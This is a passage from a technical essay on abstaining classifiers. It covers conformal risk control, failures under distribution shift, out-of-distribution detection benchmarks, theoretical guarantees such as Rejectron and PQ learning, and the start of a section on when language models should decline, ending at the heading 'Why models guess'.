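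Gogulapati did this with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 5%. He compared 315 combinations of five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes, and divided a 5% chance of failure equally among them. The chosen threshold, on entropy, accepted 846 of the 1,000 images, and 15 of those (1.8%) were errors. The upper bound on the error rate was 4.03%, within the 5% limit. A 95% bound for this threshold alone would have been about 2.7%, but the bound had to account for all 315 combinations. On 10,000 test images, the threshold gave coverage of 84.82% and a selective risk of 2.05%.

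A builder can reduce this penalty by testing fewer thresholds. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes a method called SGR that uses a binary search. With 1,000 calibration examples, SGR tests at most ten thresholds and gives each a tenth of the permitted chance of failure.

Small calibration sets limit which thresholds can be certified. With 250 images, Gogulapati's entropy threshold had coverage of only about 71%, and no threshold on the distance score could meet the 5% limit. Zhou and Wang calculate that with 200 examples and a permitted failure probability of 10%, a threshold must accept at least 149 of them to meet a 5% limit, even if every accepted prediction is right. At that limit, their certified thresholds accepted almost no inputs.

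Conformal risk control, a related method, limits the expected loss on the next input instead of giving a bound that holds with high probability. Suppose the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. For each candidate threshold, the builder counts the wrong answers among n calibration examples, adds one, and divides by n + 1. The builder then picks the most permissive threshold that keeps the result within the limit. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers on those examples.

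Standard conformal risk control can limit wrong answers as a share of all inputs. If that limit is 1% and the system answers only half of the inputs, its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, may be as high as 2%. The method can't limit selective risk directly, because it requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. If one of a system's ten answers is wrong, for example, a stricter threshold that removes five correct answers raises selective risk from 10% to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such losses, with a guarantee that depends on how much the chosen threshold could change if the data changed slightly. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide whether to answer and a second to decide how many labels the answer should include.

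### When deployment differs from calibration

These guarantees assume that calibration examples and future inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. Random draws from one population satisfy this assumption. It fails if the clinic buys a new camera, or if the system receives photos of tattoos when the calibration set contained none. The limit then does not apply to how often the system will answer the tattoo photos.

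Zhou and Wang measured the effect by dividing synthetic data into six groups. When all the groups appeared in both calibration and testing, the certified thresholds exceeded their limit in at most 1% of trials. When three groups appeared only in testing, the same methods exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with a permitted 10%. They then tested a detector of AI-generated images on pictures from seven generators. At a limit of 20%, the result depended almost entirely on which generators were missing from calibration. The certified threshold never exceeded the limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always exceeded it when the test included all three.

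Calibrating on each group separately and using the strictest threshold brought the failures in the synthetic test back to 7% or less. At a limit of 10%, however, coverage dropped from 62% to 2%.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 methods on seven datasets, using models that predict a number from a table of measurements. Each method had to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In one dataset, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older concrete. Under the original conditions, conformal methods' ranges contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the largest shifts, the average for the 11 methods that always answer fell to between 40% and 75%.

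Models based on decision trees failed because their predictions stop changing beyond the training data. For buildings with more glass than any in training, two such models predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as at the edge of the training data, but the true average was 25.4. The ranges that ensembles predicted were a somewhat better guide to their errors. These ranges tended to be wider where the predictions were worse, but contained the true value only 60% of the time.

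The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input, and abstains when too few do. Under the largest shifts, it abstained on 85% of inputs on average. Abstaining is sensible when evidence is missing, but some of the remaining answers were still unreliable. On older concrete, the method answered only 3% of inputs, and its predicted range contained the true strength for 67% of those. Tuning models on the original data didn't help either, since better results there did not predict better results under the largest shifts.

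Classification shows a similar pattern. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares selective classifiers with an ideal selector that rejects all errors before any correct answers. The classifiers fell further short of this ideal as the test data became less like the training data. The tests included tissue images from a hospital system that was not in the training data.

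When the inputs shift, a threshold can also keep its error rate but lose coverage. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. A threshold on stated confidence reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, at 63.7% coverage. When the model received about a third as many frames from each video, its median confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as evidence that confidence does not track the available information. Yet the same threshold remained useful in this test, since it kept the error rate at about 9%, though coverage fell to 53.7%.

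### Counting the answers that break the clause

Suppose the skin-disease model receives 10,000 photographs, 2% of which are outside inputs. Its selector passes 95% of inside inputs and 30% of outside ones, and the model misclassifies 3% of the inside inputs that pass.

| | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs received | 9,800 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 9,031 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 279 | 60 |
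| Abstentions | 490 | 140 |

The system gives 9,370 answers, of which 339 are wrong, a selective risk of 3.6%. Only the 60 answers to inputs outside the domain break the clause. The other 279 errors are wrong answers to inputs inside the domain.

If the selector passed all 200 outside inputs, selective risk would rise only to about 5.0%. A builder could therefore meet a 6% limit with a system that violates the clause by answering every outside input.

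With the same selector, the system performs much worse if outside inputs become more common. If they make up 20% of the photographs, it gives 228 wrong answers to inside inputs and 600 to outside ones, and selective risk rises to about 10%. Suppose a stricter threshold passes 80% of inside inputs and 10% of outside ones. With 2% outside inputs, it prevents 40 of the 60 answers that break the clause, but it also rejects 1,470 more patients whom the model was meant to diagnose.

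### Choosing outside inputs for a test

The figure of 30% depends on which outside inputs the tester uses. Researchers distinguish between far sets, which look very different from the training data, and near sets, which resemble it. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results on both for a detector that compares images with text labels. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the detector accepted 18% of images of textures, a far set, but 61% of images in NINCO, a near set of objects from classes missing from ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the inside set, it accepted almost no handwritten digits but 37% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. A skin-disease selector tested only on chairs could reject all of them and still accept most photographs of a sixth disease.

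Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built an especially difficult near set from mislabelled ImageNet images. They started with 2,597 validation images that later annotators had been unable to assign to any ImageNet class. Two people examined each image using AI-generated descriptions, reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They kept 655 images that they could assign to a named class outside ImageNet. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

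Every tested combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of these images at the usual threshold. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the best of 21 detectors still accepted 64.4%. The images are hard because people had mistaken them for members of an ImageNet class when building the collection.

The same work shows how easily testers mislabel inputs as outside the domain. Earlier annotators had marked 474 of the images as belonging to no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found an object from an ImageNet class in 197 of them. If a tester counts such an image as outside, a selector that correctly accepts it appears to fail.

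This problem can occur when an entire class leaks into the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a document test in which a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing. The model had trained on the supposedly outside class, so the detector correctly treated it as familiar. A check of 24 standard pairs of inside and outside collections flagged only one, which was expected to be hard. The usual practice of taking outside images from a different collection therefore does not seem to cause such leaks.

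### What ranking metrics leave out

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so two detectors can have the same AUROC and behave very differently at the threshold a builder uses. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* reports that the detectors OpenMax and Gram had almost the same AUROC on textures, 0.881 and 0.880. At the threshold that accepts 95% of images inside the domain, OpenMax accepted 40% of the textures and Gram accepted 59%.

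AUROC also doesn't measure whether the model labels inside inputs correctly. Another metric, OSCR, does, by comparing the share of inside inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly with the share of outside inputs it accepts, across all thresholds. The two metrics can give opposite rankings. In Franc and colleagues' synthetic test, the density ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.88 and an OSCR of 0.82, whereas the uncertainty about the label had an AUROC of 0.76 and an OSCR of 0.86.

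Averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage has a similar weakness. In Gogulapati's experiment, entropy let through 8 errors at 50% coverage, and the combination that included distance let through 34. At 90% coverage, the figures were 281 and 286. The large difference at low coverage affects the average, but it doesn't matter to a clinic that needs the model to answer for nine patients in ten.

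A builder can avoid these problems by measuring the system's performance at the chosen threshold. The useful figures are the share of in-domain inputs it answers, the error rate on those answers, and the share of inputs it answers from each out-of-domain source. Averaging across the sources would hide the selector's failure on a set that closely resembles the domain.

### Testing without a single failure

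Suppose a selector rejects every one of n outside inputs in a test. If its true rate of answering such inputs is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q for which this probability is at least 5% is approximately

3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without an answer, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. After 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1%. If the selector answers one of the n inputs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

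The bound applies only to the source the tester sampled, and only if the draws were random and independent. A test on three thousand photographs of tattoos provides no bound for photographs of a sixth disease or for images altered to fool the selector. The tester also needs fresh inputs after each change to the system. If the builder adjusts the selector until it rejects every photograph in a fixed collection, its success on that collection is no longer evidence of a low failure rate on other photographs.

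The bound never reaches zero, however large n is. A selector that answers one outside input in a million would pass a test of 3,000 inputs 99.7% of the time but still break a requirement never to answer one. Testing can establish "never" only if the test includes every outside input. This is feasible for the 512 black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels, if someone knows which are outside. For photographs, a builder who needs "never" has to prove something about how the selector works.

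## Obtaining a guarantee when inputs can come from anywhere

Any proof about how a system treats inputs from an unknown source needs an assumption. Learning theorists have mostly assumed that the correct answers follow a rule from a known class. A few have instead assumed that inputs outside the domain differ enough from those inside it.

### Answering only where all candidate rules agree

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only for positive cases, "no" only for negative ones, and "I don't know" otherwise. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also require that, with high probability, the program abstains on only a small share of inputs like those in training. In one of their examples, which uses the tax definition of a dependant, the program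 may abstain for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose relatives in between have all died, but it must not misclassify her.

The learner keeps every candidate rule that fits the training examples and answers only when they all give the same answer. If the true rule is one of the candidates, the shared answer is correct.

Suppose 2 and 3 milligrams of a drug did not help patients, but 7 and 8 milligrams did. Each candidate rule has the form "the drug helps from dose t upwards", and every t above 3 and up to 7 fits the data. These rules all give "no" for doses up to 3 and "yes" for doses from 7 upwards, so the learner abstains only between 3 and 7, where they disagree.

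The learner also answers "yes" for 1,000 milligrams, although nobody tried a dose above 8. This is correct if the drug really does help at every dose above some threshold, but 1,000 milligrams might kill the patient. The learner has not recognised that this dose is unlike the ones in its data. Its guarantee rests entirely on the assumption that the true rule is among the candidates, and a longer list of candidates makes it more cautious:

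| Candidate rules | 1 mg | 5 mg | 7.5 mg | 1,000 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug helps from some dose upwards | No | Abstain | Yes | Yes |
| The drug helps between two doses | No | Abstain | Yes | Abstain |
| Any rule at all | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other learner guaranteed to make no errors can have higher coverage. If the list of candidates is finite, the share of inputs on which the learner abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The share shrinks similarly for thresholds, even though there are infinitely many of them. With 999 training doses, the gap around the true threshold contains on average at most 0.2% of new doses from the same source.

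Coverage can also fall to zero. Suppose all inputs lie on a circle, all the training examples are negative, and the candidate rules divide the plane with a straight line. For any new point on the circle, some line separates it from all the training points, so one candidate labels it positive and another negative. The learner therefore abstains on every new point, however many examples it has seen. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some distributions, any learner of such rules that guarantees zero errors must abstain on every input. They also show that coverage is high if the inputs come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and the training set is large enough.

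These coverage results assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, but the guarantee of correct answers holds for any input.

### Allowing a few errors

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a weaker requirement called PQ learning. P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the inputs the system will receive, which may be completely different. The learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. With high probability, it must produce a selective classifier that meets two conditions:

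- Among all inputs from Q, the share that the classifier answers wrongly is small.
- Among all inputs from P, the share that it rejects is small.

The guarantee limits rejections on P, even though the system will receive inputs from Q, because no limit on Q is possible in general. If Q has nothing in common with P, the learner may have to reject everything. A limit on P still implies a limit on Q that depends on how much P and Q overlap. The share of Q that the classifier rejects is at most the share of P that it rejects plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the smallest share of draws from P that someone would have to alter to turn them into draws from Q. If the distance is 30% and the classifier rejects 1% of P, it rejects at most 31% of Q.

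Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the same rule labels the training and test inputs, and that this rule belongs to a class with finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals.

PQ learning can include recognising a domain. If "positive" means "outside the domain", every training example is negative. Goldwasser and colleagues note that training sets like this are useful for detecting anomalies, such as abnormal scans of a kind missing from the training data. Suppose each input is a number, and the inputs outside the domain form a single unknown interval. That interval cannot contain any training number, so it must lie between two neighbouring training numbers.

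This example shows why the learner needs unlabelled test inputs. Without them, it has to decide in advance which gaps to accept. If it accepts the gap that contains the outside interval, all the test inputs may come from that interval, and then every answer is wrong. If it rejects every gap, it rejects nearly all new inputs from P. A learner that can see the test inputs can reject only the gaps where they are crowded.

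### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs and an error limit ε. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for a rule c in the class that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the test inputs not yet rejected as possible.
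3. If c disagrees with h on more than a share ε of all test inputs, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer all inputs not rejected.

Suppose there are 100 training numbers, all inside the domain, and 100 test numbers. One gap between training numbers contains 30 test numbers, another contains 8, and no other gap contains more than 2. The classifier h labels everything "inside", and ε is 5%. In the first round, the rule that disagrees most with h places the outside interval around the 30 numbers, so Rejectron rejects them. In the second round it rejects the 8. In the third round no rule disagrees with h on more than 2 numbers, so Rejectron stops. The true interval lies in a single gap, so at most 2 of the remaining answers are wrong.

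The same argument works for other classes. The true rule is always a candidate in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, all of them unrejected, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs and the algorithm could not stop. Rejectron also never rejects a training input. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The rejected region is therefore defined by a few simple rules and contains none of the n training inputs, so it is unlikely to contain many new inputs from P.

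Step 2 requires only ordinary training on an artificial data set. The data set contains one copy of each remaining test input, with the opposite of h's label, and n + 1 copies of each training input, with h's label. The rule c is the classifier that makes the fewest errors on this data set.

For any P and Q, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron answers at most a share 2ε* of Q wrongly and rejects at most a share ε* of P, where

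ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For intervals and δ = 5%, a million training inputs and a million test inputs guarantee at most 3.1% errors and 1.5% rejections. With 10,000 of each, the limits are 26% and 13%. If the VC dimension is a million, which is small for a modern neural network, the limit on errors stays above 100% until n reaches about 670 million.

In general, no PQ learner can do much better than this. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, the errors and rejections of any PQ learner add up to at least a constant times √(d/n). Reducing that total tenfold can therefore take a hundred times as many examples, whereas ordinary learning takes about ten times as many.

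A version of the guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h and the training data chooses the test inputs. Selectors that ignore the test inputs cannot offer this guarantee, because an adversary who finds a single error can send the same input repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a related algorithm in two experiments on handwritten letters, using a classifier trained only on lower-case letters. The algorithm rejected mostly capitals in one experiment and mostly repeated copies of misclassified letters in the other, and it was highly accurate on the rest.

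The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule is wrong on a small share η of the training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections add up to less than about √η. For η = 1%, that bound is on the order of 10%.

The limit on errors is a share of all test inputs, so a system can answer every outside input and stay within the limit if such inputs are rare enough. A limit on selective risk also allows this.

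### A fixed cost for each abstention

A builder who can assign a loss to abstaining, as in Chow's rule, can get a better bound. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) assign a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller loss, α, to an abstention. Their method considers what its loss on the test inputs would be if each rule that fits the training data were the true one, and chooses where to abstain so that the largest of these losses is as small as possible.

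In the example with 100 test numbers, suppose α = 0.1 and, apart from the crowded gaps, 20 gaps contain two test numbers each and 22 contain one. The outside interval may lie in any gap. Answering everything could produce 30 errors. The best choice is to abstain on all but two numbers in each crowded gap. The 34 abstentions contribute 3.4 and the errors at most 2, for a total of at most 5.4. Reducing the possible errors from 2 to 1 would take 22 more abstentions, which would add 2.2 to the total and subtract only 1.

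The expected loss per test input is at most

α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

For intervals, with n = 100,000, α = 0.1 and a distance of 10%, the bound is about 0.011. Almost all of this is the loss from abstaining on the tenth of the test inputs that P does not cover. A learner that knew which inputs these were would incur the same loss on them, so not knowing adds almost nothing. When P and Q are identical, the bound is the usual one for learning without abstention.

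The bound limits the average cost but does not separately limit answers outside the domain. In the example, the method gives answers for two numbers in the most suspicious gap because refusing them would add more cost than it could prevent.

### Why some simple rules are hard to learn this way

The bounds above limit how many examples a learner needs, but finding the right rule may still take too long. Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any data set, including one with contradictory or random labels. For many classes of rules, nobody knows a fast procedure of this kind.

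In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), Kalai and Kanade show that PQ learning needs something weaker, called reliable agnostic learning. The labels may again be arbitrary. The learner must find a rule that gives almost no false alarms and misses only slightly more positives than the best rule in the class with no false alarms. It must also do the same with positives and negatives swapped. Kalai and Kanade prove that a class has a fast PQ learner exactly when it has a fast reliable learner.

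One direction of the proof uses an algorithm called Slice-and-Dice, which trains a classifier and divides the inputs into those it labels positive and those it labels negative. Within each group, the algorithm repeatedly uses the reliable learner to find a region that contains many test inputs but almost no training inputs that the classifier labelled correctly, and rejects that region.

The equivalence implies that even some simple classes, such as conjunctions ("fever and rash and no cough"), probably have no fast PQ learner. Conjunctions are easy to learn when training and test inputs come from the same distribution. But a fast PQ learner for them would also provide a fast way to learn any "or" of conjunctions, such as "fever and rash, or cough and chest pain". Leslie Valiant asked in 1984 whether these could be learned quickly, and the question was still open in May 2026.

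Parity rules, which label an input "odd" or "even" by the number of 1s in a chosen set of its bits, are easier. Suppose a rule gives "odd" for 110 and "even" for 011. Adding the two strings bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives 101, so the rule must give "odd" for 101. A learner can answer every input that is a sum of training inputs and reject the others. It is never wrong, and with enough examples it rarely rejects inputs from P.

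### Faster algorithms when the training distribution is known

The hardness results apply to learners that must work for every training distribution P. Research since 2024 has found fast PQ learners for particular training distributions, such as a bell curve or the uniform distribution over bit strings. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives much faster versions of several of these learners.

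Their algorithm first learns a classifier from the training data. Then, counting only inputs that the classifier labels positive, it looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average is much larger over the test inputs than over the training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels them all positive. The average of x² over them is 1/3. If 1% of the test inputs equal 1,000, the average over the test inputs is about 10,000. The algorithm rejects inputs for which x² exceeds some threshold, which removes far more test inputs than training inputs. It does the same for inputs labelled negative, and repeats until no such polynomial remains.

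The proof requires that, on every input, each rule in the class lie between two low-degree polynomials whose average gap on the training distribution is small. Earlier algorithms needed the average *squared* gap to be small, which can require polynomials of much higher degree. The table compares running times for inputs with v variables when a single rule labels all training and test inputs and the permitted error and rejection rates are fixed.

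| Class of rules | Training distribution | Earlier running time | New running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a polynomial of degree 2 | Uniform over bit strings | 2^O(v) | Polynomial in v |
| Sign of a polynomial of fixed degree | Standard bell curve | 2^poly(v) | Polynomial in v |
| Combinations of a fixed number of linear rules | Any in a broad bell-like family | None known | Polynomial in v |
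| "Or" of conjunctions, size s | Uniform over bit strings | v^Õ(√s) | v^O(log² s) |

The improvement is large in theory but doesn't make every algorithm practical. For an "or" of conjunctions of size one million, ignoring constants, the exponent of v falls from 1,000 to about 190. The assumptions also don't fit medical imaging, where the distribution of photographs is not known exactly and is certainly not uniform.

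The guarantee weakens when no rule fits perfectly. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 0.1% of the training inputs and on none of the test inputs, and the algorithm may reject 5% of the training distribution. The limit on wrong answers then rises by (0.1% + 0.1%)/5%, or 4 percentage points.

### Rejecting the whole test set

A learner can also check the test inputs as a group and refuse to supply a classifier if they seem to come from a different distribution than the training inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) requires such a learner to meet two conditions, each with high probability: its classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution if it accepts, and it accepts whenever the test distribution equals the training distribution.

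One algorithm by Klivans and colleagues compares the averages of the test inputs with those of the training distribution, such as the mean of each variable and of each product of two variables. If any average differs noticeably, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. For linear rules and a bell-shaped training distribution, combining this algorithm with other methods gives a running time of v^O(log(1/ε)).

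This kind of learning is no harder than PQ learning, but it can be harder than ordinary learning. Consider rules on v variables whose answer can change only from "no" to "yes" when a variable changes from 0 to 1. Known methods of ordinary learning take roughly 2^√v steps for these rules, but Klivans and colleagues prove that a learner that tests for shift needs about 2^v. With 100 variables, ignoring constants and smaller factors, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and learning with a test for shift takes about 10³⁰.

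A clinic could use such a check to decide whether the model is fit for this month's photographs. But a small change in the inputs may make the learner reject all of them, because the definition requires acceptance only when the two distributions are equal. Chandrasekaran and colleagues provide a version that also accepts when the distributions are close. An accepted batch may still contain inputs outside the domain, because ε again limits only the share of wrong answers.

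### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A clinic often needs an answer before the rest of the month's photographs arrive. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a learner that receives T inputs one by one. Some are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and an adversary freely chooses the others, which may be the majority. The adversary cannot alter the labels, which all come from one rule in a class of VC dimension d. For each input, the learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Every wrong answer counts against it, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the fixed distribution.

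Earlier work had solved this problem for a learner that knows the fixed distribution, but Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, works without knowing it. For any a from 0 to 1/3, the builder can set the algorithm to make at most about T^(3a) wrong answers and d² × T^(1−a) wrongful abstentions, ignoring constants and logarithms. If d is small, setting a = 1/4 makes both limits about T^(3/4). For a million inputs, that is about 32,000 of each, or 3.2% of the inputs.

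Yu and Blanchard also prove that some trade-off is unavoidable. For a certain class of VC dimension 1 and any a from 0 to 1, some adversary can force an average of at least T^a/32 wrong answers or at least T^(1−a)/2 wrongful abstentions over T inputs. A learner that averages fewer than one wrong answer over a million inputs can therefore be forced to abstain wrongly at least 15,625 times.

The general guarantee for AbstainBoost assumes that the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. For some classes, including linear rules, the guarantee extends to adversaries who react to the learner's answers, but whether any algorithm can achieve this for every class of finite VC dimension is an open question. Another version of the algorithm receives the correct label only when it answers, not when it abstains. Clinics often have the opposite problem, since a specialist examines the patients the model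 refers, while the ones it diagnoses might go unchecked.

### When the learner sees nothing from outside

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a learner trained only on inside inputs can detect outside ones, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if the learner's error approaches the lowest its class of rules allows as the training set grows. The same rate of approach must hold for every pair of inside and outside distributions under consideration.

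If all pairs of distributions are allowed, detection is not learnable for any class that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The difficulty arises when the two distributions overlap. Suppose photographs of healthy skin come both from eligible patients and from people trying out the app, whose photographs count as outside. The best rule accepts such photographs if the second group is small and rejects them if it is large. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner must choose the same rule in both and will be wrong in one.

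Fang and colleagues showed that detection can remain unlearnable even if the distributions never overlap. This happens when the class of rules has a finite VC dimension, its rules can accept infinitely many inputs, and every input has a rule that rejects it. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that removing the limit on the class of rules does not help.

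Suppose a learner receives 1,000 different numbers between 0 and 1. If the inside inputs are all the numbers in this range, the learner should accept new ones. But the inside inputs may instead be a trillion particular numbers scattered through the range, and the outside inputs a trillion others scattered between them, which it should reject. A sample of 1,000 almost never contains a repeated number in either case, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart. The same problem arises with a larger sample if the collections are also larger. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection remains impossible in general even if the required sample size may depend on the distributions, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

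*GradPCA* (2025) proves that even when the inside distribution is fixed, every detector does no better than guessing against some outside distribution. That distribution only has to consist of inputs the detector accepts. If a detector accepts 95% of inside inputs and all of these outside ones, it classifies 47.5% of an equal mixture correctly.

Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that for fully connected neural networks and distributions that do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs of a fixed size is finite, but a learner might need to see an impossibly large share of them. Fang and colleagues also conclude that detection is learnable when images from outside the domain differ clearly from those inside it in both label and style. They add that builders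 should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri worked out which further assumptions are enough when the two distributions do not overlap:

| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distributions? | Learnable with one sample size for all? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Outside inputs are always more than a distance τ from inside ones | Yes | Yes, if the inside region has a limited width |
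| One of the distributions has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the inside region has a limited width |
| The inside region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | No, with two or more variables | No |
| The inside region is convex and the inside distribution has a density | Yes | No |

The basic method accepts an input only if it could not be an outside input under any permitted pair of distributions that fits the training data. When outside inputs are always more than τ away from inside inputs, the method accepts everything within τ of a training example. With training examples at 2, 3, 7 and 8 and τ = 1, it accepts numbers from 1 to 4 and from 6 to 9, and rejects 1,000.

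If its assumption holds, this method never accepts an outside input, even with very little training data. More data only reduce the number of inside inputs it rejects, but the amount needed to make that number small can be enormous. With 20 variables, a region ten times as wide as τ in every direction contains 10²⁰ cells of width τ, and in the worst case the inside inputs are spread across all of them.

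Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties of this kind. This is plausible for chairs and tattoos, but less so for a sixth disease, which may resemble a melanoma more closely than two melanomas resemble each other. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, so no positive τ would have separated them. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) relates these results to the older problem of learning a rule from positive examples alone, where progress has also depended on restricting the rules or the distributions.

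### Comparing the guarantees with the clause

The computability results on the clause take the problem class as given, whereas all these methods have to infer something about it from examples.

| Method | What it guarantees | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer where all candidates agree | Never a wrong answer | The true rule is a candidate |
| Rejectron | Wrong answers are rarely more than a small share of test inputs | The true rule is in the class, and unlabelled test inputs are available |
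| Fixed cost for abstaining | The average cost of errors and abstentions is low | The same |
| Iterative Chow Filtering | Similar to Rejectron, with faster computation | A known training distribution, unlabelled test inputs and a rule that fits both distributions well |
| Rejecting the whole test set | Wrong answers are rare in most accepted batches | A known training distribution, unlabelled test inputs and a true rule in the class |
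| AbstainBoost | Wrong answers become a negligible share over time | Correct labels arrive after each input, and the true rule is in the class |
| Accept inputs within τ of a training example | Never an answer outside the domain | Outside inputs are always more than τ away |

Only two of these guarantees are absolute, and each depends on an assumption. Requiring the candidates to agree prevents all wrong answers, and the distance rule prevents all answers outside the domain. A builder who accepts both assumptions can impose both conditions at once. In the drug example with τ = 1, the system would then answer "no" from 1 to 3 milligrams and "yes" from 7 to 9, and abstain everywhere else, including at 1,000. It would satisfy the clause and never be wrong. But the four training examples can't show that the drug has a threshold or that τ is 1, so the builder would need to know both from pharmacology.

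The methods that examine unlabelled test inputs need less knowledge of this kind, but they detect unfamiliar inputs only when these occur in groups. If a new disease starts to appear in thousands of photographs, Rejectron can reject them because they form a group that is missing from the training data. A single tattoo among 10,000 photographs forms no such group, so the system may well label it as a disease.

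## Getting language models and agents to abstain

A skin-disease model answers the same question about every photograph, whereas a language model accepts any text, including the question itself. This makes the language model's domain harder to state, because questions inside and outside it can look almost identical. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram. If the owner adds that the dog weighs 20 kilograms, the answer is 100 milligrams. Without the weight, the question has no answer, although the topic and most of the words are the same. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is therefore unlikely to distinguish the two versions.

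Non-answers are also harder to recognize. A selective classifier has a selector that is separate from its labels, so anyone can see whether it abstained. A language model writes "I don't know" like any other text, and a reply can mix an answer with a non-answer ("It depends on her weight, but 50 milligrams is typical"). Unless answers have an agreed form, somebody has to read each reply to decide whether the model abstained.

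### Four reasons to decline

A model may have to decline a request for quite different reasons:

| Reason to decline | Example | What would allow an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know | The birthday of a little-known scientist | A reliable source |
| The question has no answer or lacks information | The dose for a dog of unknown weight | The dog's weight |
| A policy forbids a reply | Help with breaking into a computer network | Permission |
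| The tools are missing | Sending an email without an email account | Access to an account |

The requirement not to answer outside the domain applies most directly to the question about the dog's dose. No dose is correct until the owner gives the dog's weight, so a model that gives any figure is answering a problem outside the class. The birthday question does have a correct answer. If the class is all questions that have answers, a model that invents a date makes an ordinary error, like a skin-disease model that misdiagnoses a melanoma. A model that replies "I don't know" avoids the error, but it is not an effective method for that class either.

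A policy can exclude questions that the model could answer correctly, sometimes only for some users. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training that lets the model refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Whether a request is inside the domain then depends on the user as well as the text, just as a patient's eligibility for EyeArt depends on more than the retinal photograph. Ravikumar recommends leaving policy refusals to separate safety tests, because counting them with admissions of ignorance would distort a measure of capability.

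### Why models guess

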